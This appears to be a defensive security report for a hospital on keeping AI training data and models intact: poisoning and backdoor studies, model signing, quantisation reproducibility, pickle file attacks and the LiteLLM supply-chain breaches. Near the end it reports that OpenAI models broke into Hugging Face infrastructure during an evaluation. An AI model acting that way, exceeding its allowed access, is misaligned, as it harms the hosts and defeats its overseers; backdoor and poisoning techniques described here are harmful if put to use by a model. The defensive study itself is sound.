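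For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. That model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made almost no difference. The pattern was the same for a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, tested by further training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. It also appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model, learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely protected it.

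This is strong evidence against the old assumption, but producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the largest model tested was small compared with today's leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as leaking data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. When they continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

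*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that later training can remove much of a poison's effect. It examines a more realistic attack, in which poison placed in public discussions on other people's websites makes a model favour one name over another. When the poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 65 million parameters chose the attacker's preferred name 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. About 40% of this effect remained after fine-tuning on instructions. Less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The model with 1.3 billion parameters is only a tenth the size of the largest one that Souly and colleagues trained, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger models.

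The number 250 isn't fixed either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that the earlier experiments all measured what chatbots write. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, goes through much more training after pretraining, and the poison would have to survive all of it and then make the agent take an action.

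### The advice from the NSA, CISA and their partners

The May 2025 guidance covers data security from collection to deletion. Its ten general practices start with using reliable sources and recording provenance, then using hashes and digital signatures. The rest are trusted computing infrastructure, access control, encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. The agencies recommend signature methods that would withstand attacks by a quantum computer, which makes sense for medical data that a hospital may keep for decades.

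For lists of web addresses, they adopt the defence of Carlini and colleagues, in which the publisher attaches hashes and the downloader discards any image that does not match its hash. They add that the publisher should download the images again from time to time and remove or flag any that have changed. Their rule for the organisation's own database is stricter. If the database's certificate fails the check before a training run, the operator should abort the training and audit the whole database. This rule fills one of the gaps in SEC.RQ.9.

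The agencies acknowledge that no trusted editor has reviewed text and images crawled from the open web, and that there is no original version to hash. They suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. They advise organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now. This would rule out much public data for most hospitals.

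Some of the agencies' advice is weaker. They recommend adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples if there are only a few. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents work about equally well however much clean text surrounds them. The agencies also say that a gradual decline in a model's performance probably comes from ordinary changes in its inputs, while an abrupt one suggests an attack. This distinction may help detect crude poisoning, but a backdoor causes no decline until someone uses the trigger.

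They also want suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. The certificate lets the hospital hold the supplier responsible, but because it covers only known compromises, a supplier can sign it honestly without checking thoroughly.

### C2PA credentials for datasets

If every supplier invents its own manifest format, every hospital needs different software for each supplier. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a common format for Content Credentials, which are signed records of where a photo or video came from and who edited it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to datasets and models.

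If the dataset is a single file, one credential with the file's hash is enough. If it consists of many files, a credential for the whole dataset lists them as "ingredients", and individual images can also have their own credentials. C2PA normally puts the credential inside the photo or video, but this doesn't work for the text and binary files that make up most training data, so their credential goes in a separate file next to them. Large collections can use a compact list of addresses and hashes, much like the manifests described above.

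The guidance also recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset, a useful precaution that hospitals could easily miss. An attacker who can't change the training images might still replace the test images with easy ones, and the hospital would then overestimate its classifier. C2PA also mentions tampering with the order of the training examples as a way to poison a model.

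C2PA's main addition to a plain manifest is links between files. The record for an unpacked dataset can identify the compressed file it came from, and the record for a fine-tuned model can identify both its base model and its fine-tuning data. If every supplier used the format, the hospital could trace a finished model back to the original images.

C2PA claims too much when it says that a model trained with protected data and software can make "secure predictions", because a credential protects a mislabelled X-ray just as well as a correct one. The agencies recommend Content Credentials more cautiously, quoting a warning that the metadata alone cannot show whether content is true. One of C2PA's sample lists also uses SHA-1, an old hash method, for a file. Researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest supplier could prepare such a pair, get the harmless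 file approved and deliver the other. The hospital should therefore insist on SHA-256 or better.

### Vetting, filtering and tracing

If data was bad from the beginning, the hospital has to check its content and the people who supplied it. This is feasible with a partner clinic. Suppose a technician has relabelled 100 of the clinic's 10,000 scans. If the hospital's own radiologists read 300 scans at random, their chance of seeing at least one false label is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. They would still have to tell a false label from an honest disagreement, but several suspicious labels from the same technician would be reason to contact the clinic.

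The same method is impractical for web text. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million. People would need to read about three million documents to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

Developers use automatic filters, which are good at removing obviously bad data but not at finding carefully made poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a collection of mathematics problems and tried to find them with three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge. Most configurations found none, because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers.

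Nonsense pages can get through the filters on web datasets. Some website owners run Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched part of FineWeb, a public text dataset, for pages from one such maze. It found one of the 36 that crawlers had captured in the period concerned. The page included a sentence about the Red Sox playing the Dutch outside the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter correctly classified the page as English, with 98.5% confidence. The rate is low, but nobody had designed these pages to get past a filter, as an attacker would.

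Tracing helps once somebody has discovered poisoned data by other means. If a clinic reports that a technician falsified labels in March, the hospital needs to know which images came from that clinic in March, which versions of the dataset included them and which models it trained on those versions. Public data needs to be traceable too, and the European standards body ETSI requires developers to record its source and the date. Maruseac (2025), in *From Model to Trust*, describes plans to make such searches routine. The Open Source Security Foundation already has a project for signing models, and he proposes adding dataset hashes to the same manifest, so that a company could check before deploying its models whether any had been trained on a poisoned dataset.

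The hospital can do this on a small scale with its manifests and its log of changes. It needs both because the classifier was trained on the smaller images, whose hashes do not appear in any clinic's manifest.

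## Keeping a model intact between training and use

When the training job finishes, it writes the classifier to disk as several files. These may then pass through a storage server, a model hub and a clinic's computer, and anyone with write access to any of them can alter or replace the model. SEC.RQ.10 requires the model to keep its integrity between training and use. The training platform has to record a hash of each file as soon as it exists, because a second training run would give different weights and could not reproduce the original hashes.

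The hospital can protect its model with the hashes, manifests and digital signatures it already uses for its images, but model developers lacked a common format. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software for signing models of any size and file type, developed as a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In June, the foundation turned the software's signature format into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

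### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format and the commands. For the hospital's classifier, the process would go like this:

1. The training job hashes every file that belongs to the model, including the settings as well as the weights.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a statement, which serves as the manifest.
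3. It signs the statement with a private key.
4. It packs the statement, the signature and whatever a verifier needs to check it (a public key or a certificate) into a small file called a bundle. The bundle sits next to the model, whose own files stay as they were.
5. Before loading the model, the inference server checks the signature and confirms that it comes from the hospital's training job.
6. The server hashes the files again and loads the model only if every hash matches.

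*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that a publisher use one signature for the whole list of file hashes. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights of one version with the settings of another. Because each file in the list has its own hash, a computer can calculate the hashes in parallel, and a user who needs only one of several versions in a folder can check just that version.

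The identity check in step 5 is easy to neglect, but without it an attacker could replace the classifier and sign the replacement with his own account. The OMS verification command therefore requires the expected signer's identity when the publisher has signed through Sigstore, a signing service described below. The server must also refuse a model that has no bundle, or the attacker could avoid the check by deleting the bundle. As with datasets, the server should accept only the version the hospital has approved.

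CoSAI advises signing as early as possible. If the hospital signs the model only at publication, an insider can alter the files after training, and the signature will cover the altered version. Users should check the files right after downloading them and again just before loading them. The hub can also check uploads and reject any that contain files not listed in the manifest. A hospital may add its own rules at this point, such as refusing file formats that can run code when opened.

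### What a thief can do with a stolen key

Traditionally, a publisher signs models with the same private key for years. A thief who copies the key can sign any number of malicious models on his own computer, and the publisher may not notice until one of them turns up. The publisher then has to persuade every user to stop trusting the key. Some organisations keep the key in a hardware device that signs models but never releases the key, which makes the key much harder to copy.

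With Sigstore, publishers don't have to keep a signing key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training job first proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to this identity and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the publisher stores proof of the log entry with the model so that users can still verify the signature years after the certificate expires.

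The log also lets a company look for signatures that it did not make. A rogue insider can still release a model as if the company had signed it, but this leaves a public record that somebody at the company has to be watching for. Sigstore slightly overstates the protection in suggesting that the insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company".

| What the attacker obtains | What it allows | How the publisher might notice |
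|---|---|---|
| A long-lived private key | Valid signatures on any model, until users stop trusting the key | A forged model turns up |
| A Sigstore signing key whose certificate has expired | No new valid signatures | There is nothing to notice |
| The login of the person or program that signs | New certificates and valid signatures, until the publisher closes the account | The log contains an unexpected entry |
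| Control of the training job | A genuine signature on a doctored model | The log looks normal |

The last row matters most. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result itself. CoSAI gives the attack as an example of what can happen when a signing key leaks, but short-lived certificates would not have helped. For the hospital, SEC.RQ.10 therefore depends heavily on SEC.RQ.13, the requirement to secure the training platform.

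A public log also reduces privacy because it reveals who signs models and when. A hospital that does not want to disclose this can run a private Sigstore service or sign with an ordinary key, both of which OMS supports.

### How long it takes to hash a large model

Larger models take longer to hash because a hash has to cover every byte. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) measured this in *Sentry* for GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash method, compared with 34 seconds to save it to disk. At that rate, a 100 GB model would take about five minutes. An image classifier the size of ResNet152, a 270 MB model with 60 million parameters, would take less than a second, so hashing time is no reason for a hospital to skip the check on a typical X-ray classifier.

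Sentry speeds up the work by hashing the model on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with hashing on a 64-core AMD processor, using five models with 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The largest speedup was 269-fold, for GPT2-XL with the hash method SHA3. If SHA3 was the method that took 26 seconds, the GPU took about a tenth of a second.

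For SHA-256, which most people use, the speedup on the same GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times, and it reached 52.4 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The difference arises because modern CPUs have special instructions that already make SHA-256 fast. The comparison also favours the GPU somewhat, because the program hashed the model on the CPU as a single stream, which can't use 64 cores. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from working in parallel rather than from the GPU itself.

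A Merkle tree gives a different result from an ordinary hash of the same file, so a user can't use Sentry to speed up checking a signature made over an ordinary hash. The publisher has to sign the tree's root.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, make broader claims for a similar system from Intel. They say that checking a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU. The GPU time is plausible, since moving the model to the GPU takes about three seconds at the connection speed they give (32 GB per second). The time for an ordinary processor is harder to reconcile with their estimate that one could check 10,000 models of 50 GB each in 50 to 100 hours, which works out at roughly 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. Gan and Ghodsi's timings are therefore a better guide.

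Checking the model on the GPU is safer as well as faster. If the server checks the model in ordinary memory and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker with access to either memory could change the weights in between. Hashing the weights on the GPU closes most of this gap. The hashing program could still report a false result, though, and Spoczynski and Melara leave this problem to future Intel hardware that would attest to the GPU as well as the processor.

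### Why the signature fails on a converted model

Many people run a version of a model that somebody has changed, for a good reason, since the original developer signed the files. Fine-tuning deliberately changes the weights. Conversion puts the same weights into a different file format. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer.

A simple form of quantisation divides each weight in a block by a shared scale and stores the result as a small whole number. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.12, −0.31 and 0.68 become 1, −3 and 7. When the model runs, the program multiplies these by the scale and gets 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7, which is usually close enough. But the quantised file has different bytes, so its hash no longer matches the signed one, and the signature check fails just as it would after a malicious change.

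CoSAI says that whoever changes a model should sign the new version and link it to the old one. If a company quantises a signed medical model, for instance, it would sign a statement that the new file came from that model by a given process. A hospital using the new file would know whom to blame if the statement were false, but it would still have to take the company's word for it, because a dishonest company could add a backdoor during quantisation and sign the result.

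### Can anyone reproduce the quantised file?

Programmers solve a similar problem with reproducible builds, which let anyone recompile a program's source code and get a file that matches the publisher's bit for bit. Over 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system passed such a test. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether the same approach works for quantised models.

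They took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Two had no model weights in this format. For each of the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could obtain everything needed to repeat the quantisation: the original weights, the version of the quantisation program, any calibration data, and details of the computer and compiler. None provided all of it.

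No file could have passed on its metadata alone, because GGUF has no field for the computer or compiler. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the models' descriptions. Nineteen gave the version of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler or the type of processor used for quantisation. The original weights and any calibration data were much easier to find. 148 repositories offered them by a generous count and 111 by a strict one.

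Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files, two from each of four repositories belonging to a publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the published information, they could reproduce one. After working out two missing details, they could reproduce seven on a computer with an x86 processor (the type in most PCs and servers) and five on an Apple computer.

One missing detail was the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests about four bits per weight, but the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 published versions of one small model. They failed every time when they used only the label, but reproduced all 23 after copying the recipe from the files.

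The other detail was how the computer rounds. Some processors can multiply and add in a single step and round once, whereas others round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.21 × 1.2 + 10. The exact answer is 11.452, which rounds to 11.5. If the computer first rounds the product to 1.45, the sum is 11.45, halfway between 11.4 and 11.5, and the usual convention of rounding ties to the even digit gives 11.4. A difference this small can make the quantisation program choose another scale for a block of weights, which also changes the stored numbers.

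A single compiler setting turns off the combined step. In a separate test with this setting, the two computers produced identical files for all four types of quantisation. The setting made no meaningful difference to the model's quality, with a perplexity of 10.750 instead of 10.744. However, the setting isn't the default in llama.cpp, and the developers had not adopted the proposed change as of September 2026.

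Publishers often run the model on sample text to find out which weights matter most, and the quantisation program uses the resulting calibration file. Liu and Tsai repeated the run with the same text and got values that typically differed by about 0.005%. Those differences changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays of weights, so a publisher has to supply the calibration file rather than just the sample text.

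It may be impossible to verify some older models by reproducing their files. Of the eight files, the only one Liu and Tsai never reproduced came from an older version of llama.cpp. Four honest attempts to reproduce another model of that age gave three different files, none matching the published one, so a mismatch in such a case is not evidence of tampering.

### Why a near match is not good enough

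A file that is almost identical to the rebuilt one may still have been tampered with. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering could be hidden among the differences that occur without it. In a model with 1.1 billion quantised weights, an attacker could make about two million small random changes before Liu and Tsai's statistical test would detect them, if the verifier doesn't know which computer made the file.

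Random changes do little damage, but carefully chosen ones can be effective. Liu and Tsai edited only the weights that represent a single word, keeping each change below the test's threshold. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack failed on one of three prompts, but it shows that a verifier needs an exact match.

Checking a random sample of the file doesn't work well either. Suppose a model has a million blocks of weights, and an attacker has changed ten. A verifier who rebuilds a random fraction *f* of the blocks misses all ten with probability of about (1 − *f*)¹⁰. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she must rebuild about 26% of the model. If the attacker has changed only one block, she must rebuild 95% of the model.

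### Signing the steps as well as the result

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a list of all the inputs: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the program version and compiler settings, and the other files that come with the model. Independent volunteers or companies would then repeat the quantisation and publish signed results in a public log. Ordinary users would only need to look up whether the results matched.

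They also want llama.cpp to make reproducible quantisation the default and record its version and settings in each file, and standards for model provenance to require the calibration file and these settings. The proposals are sensible and mostly easy to carry out, but somebody has to rebuild the quantised files to check them. Debian has a network of people who do this for software, and quantised models would need one too. Where exact reproduction is impossible, as it may be for quantisation methods that run on GPUs, special hardware could instead attest which program produced the file.

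In the meantime, a hospital can download the original model, check the developer's signature, quantise the model on its own computer and sign the result. This takes more storage and some technical skill, but it removes an unknown party from the chain, which is also the aim of SEC.RQ.11.

### A genuine signature on a bad model

A signed model, like a signed dataset, can be bad from the start, because the developer's signature is valid even if the developer trained the model on poisoned data or deliberately put a backdoor in it. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance or robustness, but it also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That is wishful thinking, since a signature could just as well prove that the producer released the faulty model.

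Insiders pose a similar problem. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for sabotaging an AI project. Gan and Ghodsi cite the case as a reason to verify models regularly. Regular verification would catch an intern who altered a finished model, but not one who interfered with the training before anything was signed.

Even an exact rebuild can give false reassurance. In an attack called *Mind the Gap*, the attacker prepares a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after quantisation. Nobody tampers with the quantisation step, so a volunteer who repeats it gets the same harmful file and reports a match. Liu and Tsai ran the attack's code on a small model and could not get it to work, which is weak evidence either way. It is still prudent for a hospital to test the version it will run, because a quantised copy is a different model from the original.

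Files other than the weights can carry a backdoor too. Most chat models come with a template, a short piece of text and code that formats the conversation as input for the model. Researchers have built backdoors into these templates without changing the weights. Checking a manifest that lists only the weights would not detect an altered template, which is a good reason for OMS to cover the whole folder.

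### How many models have signatures?

NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption. By its own account in CoSAI's guide, every NVIDIA model published in the company's NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature, and NGC was the first major hub to do this at scale. This was easier for NVIDIA because it both makes these models and runs the catalogue. Hugging Face and Kaggle host models from many people, and when the signing software came out in April 2025, Maruseac and colleagues noted that these hubs gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developers had trained. The software's developers designed it to let hubs check signatures on upload and show the result on the model's page.

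NVIDIA's figure counts the signatures made but doesn't measure how often users check them. To check one, a user has to install a program, find out who should have signed the model and run a command. Most of the popular programs for downloading image datasets ignored hashes even when publishers provided them, which suggests that model signatures may go unchecked too. Users are more likely to benefit if the software that loads a model checks the signature automatically and refuses to continue when the check fails. The hospital can already set up its own inference server this way.

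### Testing where an unsigned model came from

Suppose the hospital wants to draft X-ray reports with an unsigned language model that is said to derive from a well-known one. It can't verify the files, but it can test whether the model behaves as if it were derived from the well-known one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a method that needs only the ability to send prompts and read the answers.

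To check whether an unsigned model is related to its supposed parent, a tester sends the same random prompts to both and counts how often they produce the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester also compares the unsigned model with control models that are certainly not its ancestors. If the supposed parent agrees with it significantly more often than every control does, the tester concludes that the two are related.

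With more prompts, the test can detect a smaller lead. If the supposed parent agrees with the unsigned model on 50% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control agrees with it on 47%, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, which is above the usual limit of 5%. With the same percentages on 3,000 prompts, the probability falls to about 1%, and the lead counts as significant. The method also applies a stricter limit to some comparisons, because a tester who makes many comparisons is more likely to find a lead by luck.

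Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the relationships that the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of all the real ones. Using more prompts uncovered more relationships but also produced more false alarms, because the test began to pick up small similarities between unrelated models. The researchers got similar accuracy with only 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the known models tend to disagree.

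The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With just four random controls, only 55% of the reported relationships were real in a group of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% were real in a more varied group. If the unsigned model specialises in medicine, the controls should include other medical models. Otherwise, the test may report a relationship when the models only share a vocabulary.

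The test is most useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers discover a backdoor in a popular model, a hospital with poor records can use the test to find out which of its own models probably descend from the compromised one. Companies can also use it to look for copies of their models that violate their licences. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to fool the test, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin could alter the model's answers.

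The bigger problem for integrity is that a tampered copy is still a descendant of the original. If an attacker adds a backdoor to the well-known model and uploads the result, it will easily pass a check of its origin, since it gives nearly the same answers as the original until somebody uses the trigger. The hospital would learn that the model's claimed origin is probably true, but not whether anyone had tampered with it since.

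## Securing the training and deployment platforms and the code they run

An intruder who controls the training server can alter the classifier before the hospital signs it, and one who controls the inference server can skip the signature check. The integrity checks therefore depend on SEC.RQ.13 and SEC.RQ.14, the requirements to secure the two platforms.

An intruder can get this control without a password, through the large amount of outside code that both platforms run. SEC.RQ.16 covers part of that code, the machine-learning and serialisation libraries. According to Marchal and colleagues, the damage depends on where a bad library runs. On an inference server, it can change an incoming X-ray or an outgoing prediction, even if the model is intact. In federated learning, each hospital picks its own libraries, so a few hospitals probably have a bad one, but it affects only the updates they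 send. A bad library on the parameter server can put a backdoor in every hospital's model.

### Model files that run code

Python, the language of most machine-learning software, has a built-in serialisation format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and an instruction can call almost any Python function. This makes the format very flexible, but it also means that whoever writes the file chooses which functions run. In simplified form:

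```
ordinary file    call make_array   with  0.12, -0.31, 0.68

doctored file    call run_command  with  "send the stored passwords to ..."
                 call make_array   with  0.12, -0.31, 0.68
```

A doctored model file can contain a command that Python runs while loading the file. A hospital that loads such a file still gets a working classifier with the right weights, so it sees nothing unusual. The command has the same rights as the program that opened the file, which on a training server may include access to every patient's images.

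Safetensors, a file format developed by Hugging Face, stores only numbers and a description of them. The file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights, and the rest is the weights. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker who wanted to use the file to run malicious code would need to find a bug in the program that reads it.

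A model download can contain unsafe code even if its weights file is safe. Some models with unusual architectures come with their own Python files, which run when the model loads if the user allows it. The hospital could set a rule that its servers load only safetensors files and never run code supplied with a model. To test the rule, the tester makes a pickle file that creates an empty text file when opened, then tries to load the pickle file on the server. The server must refuse, and the text file must not appear. If an older model exists only as a pickle file, the hospital can convert it to safetensors on a spare computer with no network connection, passwords or patient data.

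Scanners offer weaker protection. A typical scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and raises an alarm if it finds a function on a list of dangerous ones, such as those that run system commands. This catches simple attacks but misses harmful functions that are not on the list, and it may miss a file compressed in a way the scanner can't open. An attacker can also deliberately corrupt the file after the malicious instruction. Python runs the instruction before it reaches the error, but a scanner may give up on the damaged file and report nothing.

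Allowing only the few functions that a model file needs is safer, and recent versions of the training library PyTorch do this by default. Neither method checks the weights for a backdoor.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

LiteLLM is a free Python library that connects programs to AI services from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026, attackers used it to steal passwords from its users. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer trace the attack to the automated system that tested and published new versions.

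One step in this system ran Trivy, a free program that checks software for security problems. The system didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, and it ran one that attackers had tampered with. All the steps shared one environment, so the tampered scanner could read the permanent credentials stored there for publishing LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python packages.

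On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI without changing the public source code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled the company's own. The second version included a startup file, so the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM.

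The company states that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the usual total of about 1,700 a minute for all versions. PyPI also received its first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. FutureSearch claims credit for that report in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

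Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists the alleged contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents.

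These figures come from the hackers and from court filings, and Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the group's claims. It was unclear how Lapsus$ obtained the data. The consequences for Mercor are better established. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes their claims.

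Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. The companies behind those domains had information exposed, but not all of them necessarily suffered a break-in.

### Which requirement would have stopped it

Following SEC.RQ.16 could have stopped the attack at two points. LiteLLM's developers could have specified an exact version of Trivy and checked its hash, and their users could have done the same with LiteLLM. Customers who ran the company's official Docker image, a ready-made package of LiteLLM and everything it needs, were not affected because the image specified exact versions.

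However, SEC.RQ.16, taken literally, applies only to machine-learning and serialisation libraries, and Trivy is neither. The hospital should extend the requirement to all outside code on its platforms, including its security tools. Marchal and colleagues also want library providers to be trusted, but that would not have helped, because people had good reason to trust both LiteLLM and Trivy.

The standard way to fix versions is a lock file, which lists every package a program needs with its exact version and hash. The installer then refuses any other file. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers without hashes is not a lock file. It estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and fetched the latest one.

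A lock file can also lock in a malicious package. If the hospital had created its lock file at noon (UTC) on 24 March, it could have recorded the hash of a malicious package and kept installing that package from then on. PyPI therefore recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores recent versions, such as those released in the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both malicious versions.

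Security fixes need to bypass the cooldown, or the hospital would remain open to known attacks for three more days. The cooldown also depends on somebody else finding the malware in time, so an attacker whose code does nothing suspicious for its first week might get past it.

PyPI also advises developers to replace permanent publishing credentials with Trusted Publishers, a service that gives the release system a short-lived credential for each release. The service includes a signed record of how the package was published, so users can notice a release that didn't come through the normal system.

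### A second attack, with valid signatures

After March, LiteLLM's developers adopted Trusted Publishers and made other improvements. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes signed Docker images and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. But on 21 October 2026, attackers got the improved system to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the LiteLLM attack to a master key that the company had put in a public code repository in May. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that staff noticed and removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key itself. In October, an attacker used it to get into an internal tool and from there gained access to the company's code.

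The attacker obtained login tokens (secret strings that programs use in place of a password) for three engineers. One token was enough to switch off the protection on the code and change the release process so that it took code from an account called "Berri-AI" instead of the genuine "BerriAI". The attacker used another token to approve the release. This step was meant to involve a second person, but it offered no protection because the attacker held both people's tokens. The attacker used the last token to delete the records.

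The malicious package was on PyPI for less than two hours. Martin cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

The table compares what different precautions by a user would have achieved.

| Precaution | March: upload with stolen credentials | October: build by a hijacked release system |
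|---|---|---|
| Lock file made before the attack | Blocks the package | Blocks the package |
| Three-day cooldown | Blocks the package | Blocks the package |
| Check for a record from the normal release system | No help, because the project did not yet use Trusted Publishers | No help, because the normal system made the release |
| Check of the source named in the Docker image's build record | Does not apply, because the attack did not affect the official image | Reveals the wrong account name, if the check compares it exactly |
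| Comparison of the package with the public source code | Reveals the added code | Reveals the added code |

Comparing a package with its source takes the most work, especially if part of the package is compiled. A hospital should start with a lock file and a cooldown, because they take little work and do not depend on the developer's own security.

### Bills of materials

A hospital could have installed LiteLLM in March without choosing to, because other packages depend on it. The LiteLLM team specifically warned users of AI agent frameworks about this. To find out whether it was affected, the hospital would need a bill of materials for each system, listing all its software components and the components they contain. It could then search these lists for the two malicious versions in minutes.

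A bill of materials for a model also covers its data and its parent model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software, have fields for these. The list for the hospital's classifier might look like this:

```
model            chest X-ray classifier, version 4, hash of the weights
base model       name, publisher, hash of the weights
training data    version 12, hash of the signed manifest
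libraries        every package in the training job, with version and hash
tools            image-resizing program, security scanner, with versions
```

The last line is easy to forget. Trivy was never part of LiteLLM, so a list of the finished product's components would not have included it. The hospital needs to list everything that runs on its training platform, including programs that leave nothing in the model.

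The list makes the search after an attack much quicker, but it doesn't block anything by itself. It can also be incomplete. For example, a list made from the lock file won't show code that a library downloads when it runs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A model hub is also a platform, but the hospital can't secure it. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its models had done this during an evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used.

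Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. According to Fortune (2026), a 23-page report followed in late July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the later findings showed no unauthorised change to code or release processes and no sign of bulk copying from databases. He rightly points out that these findings have limits, since the absence of a malicious package, for example, does not prove that the intruder was unable to publish one.

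Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. These steps help guard against account misuse, but a hospital can't use them to check whether a model is still the one its developer uploaded.

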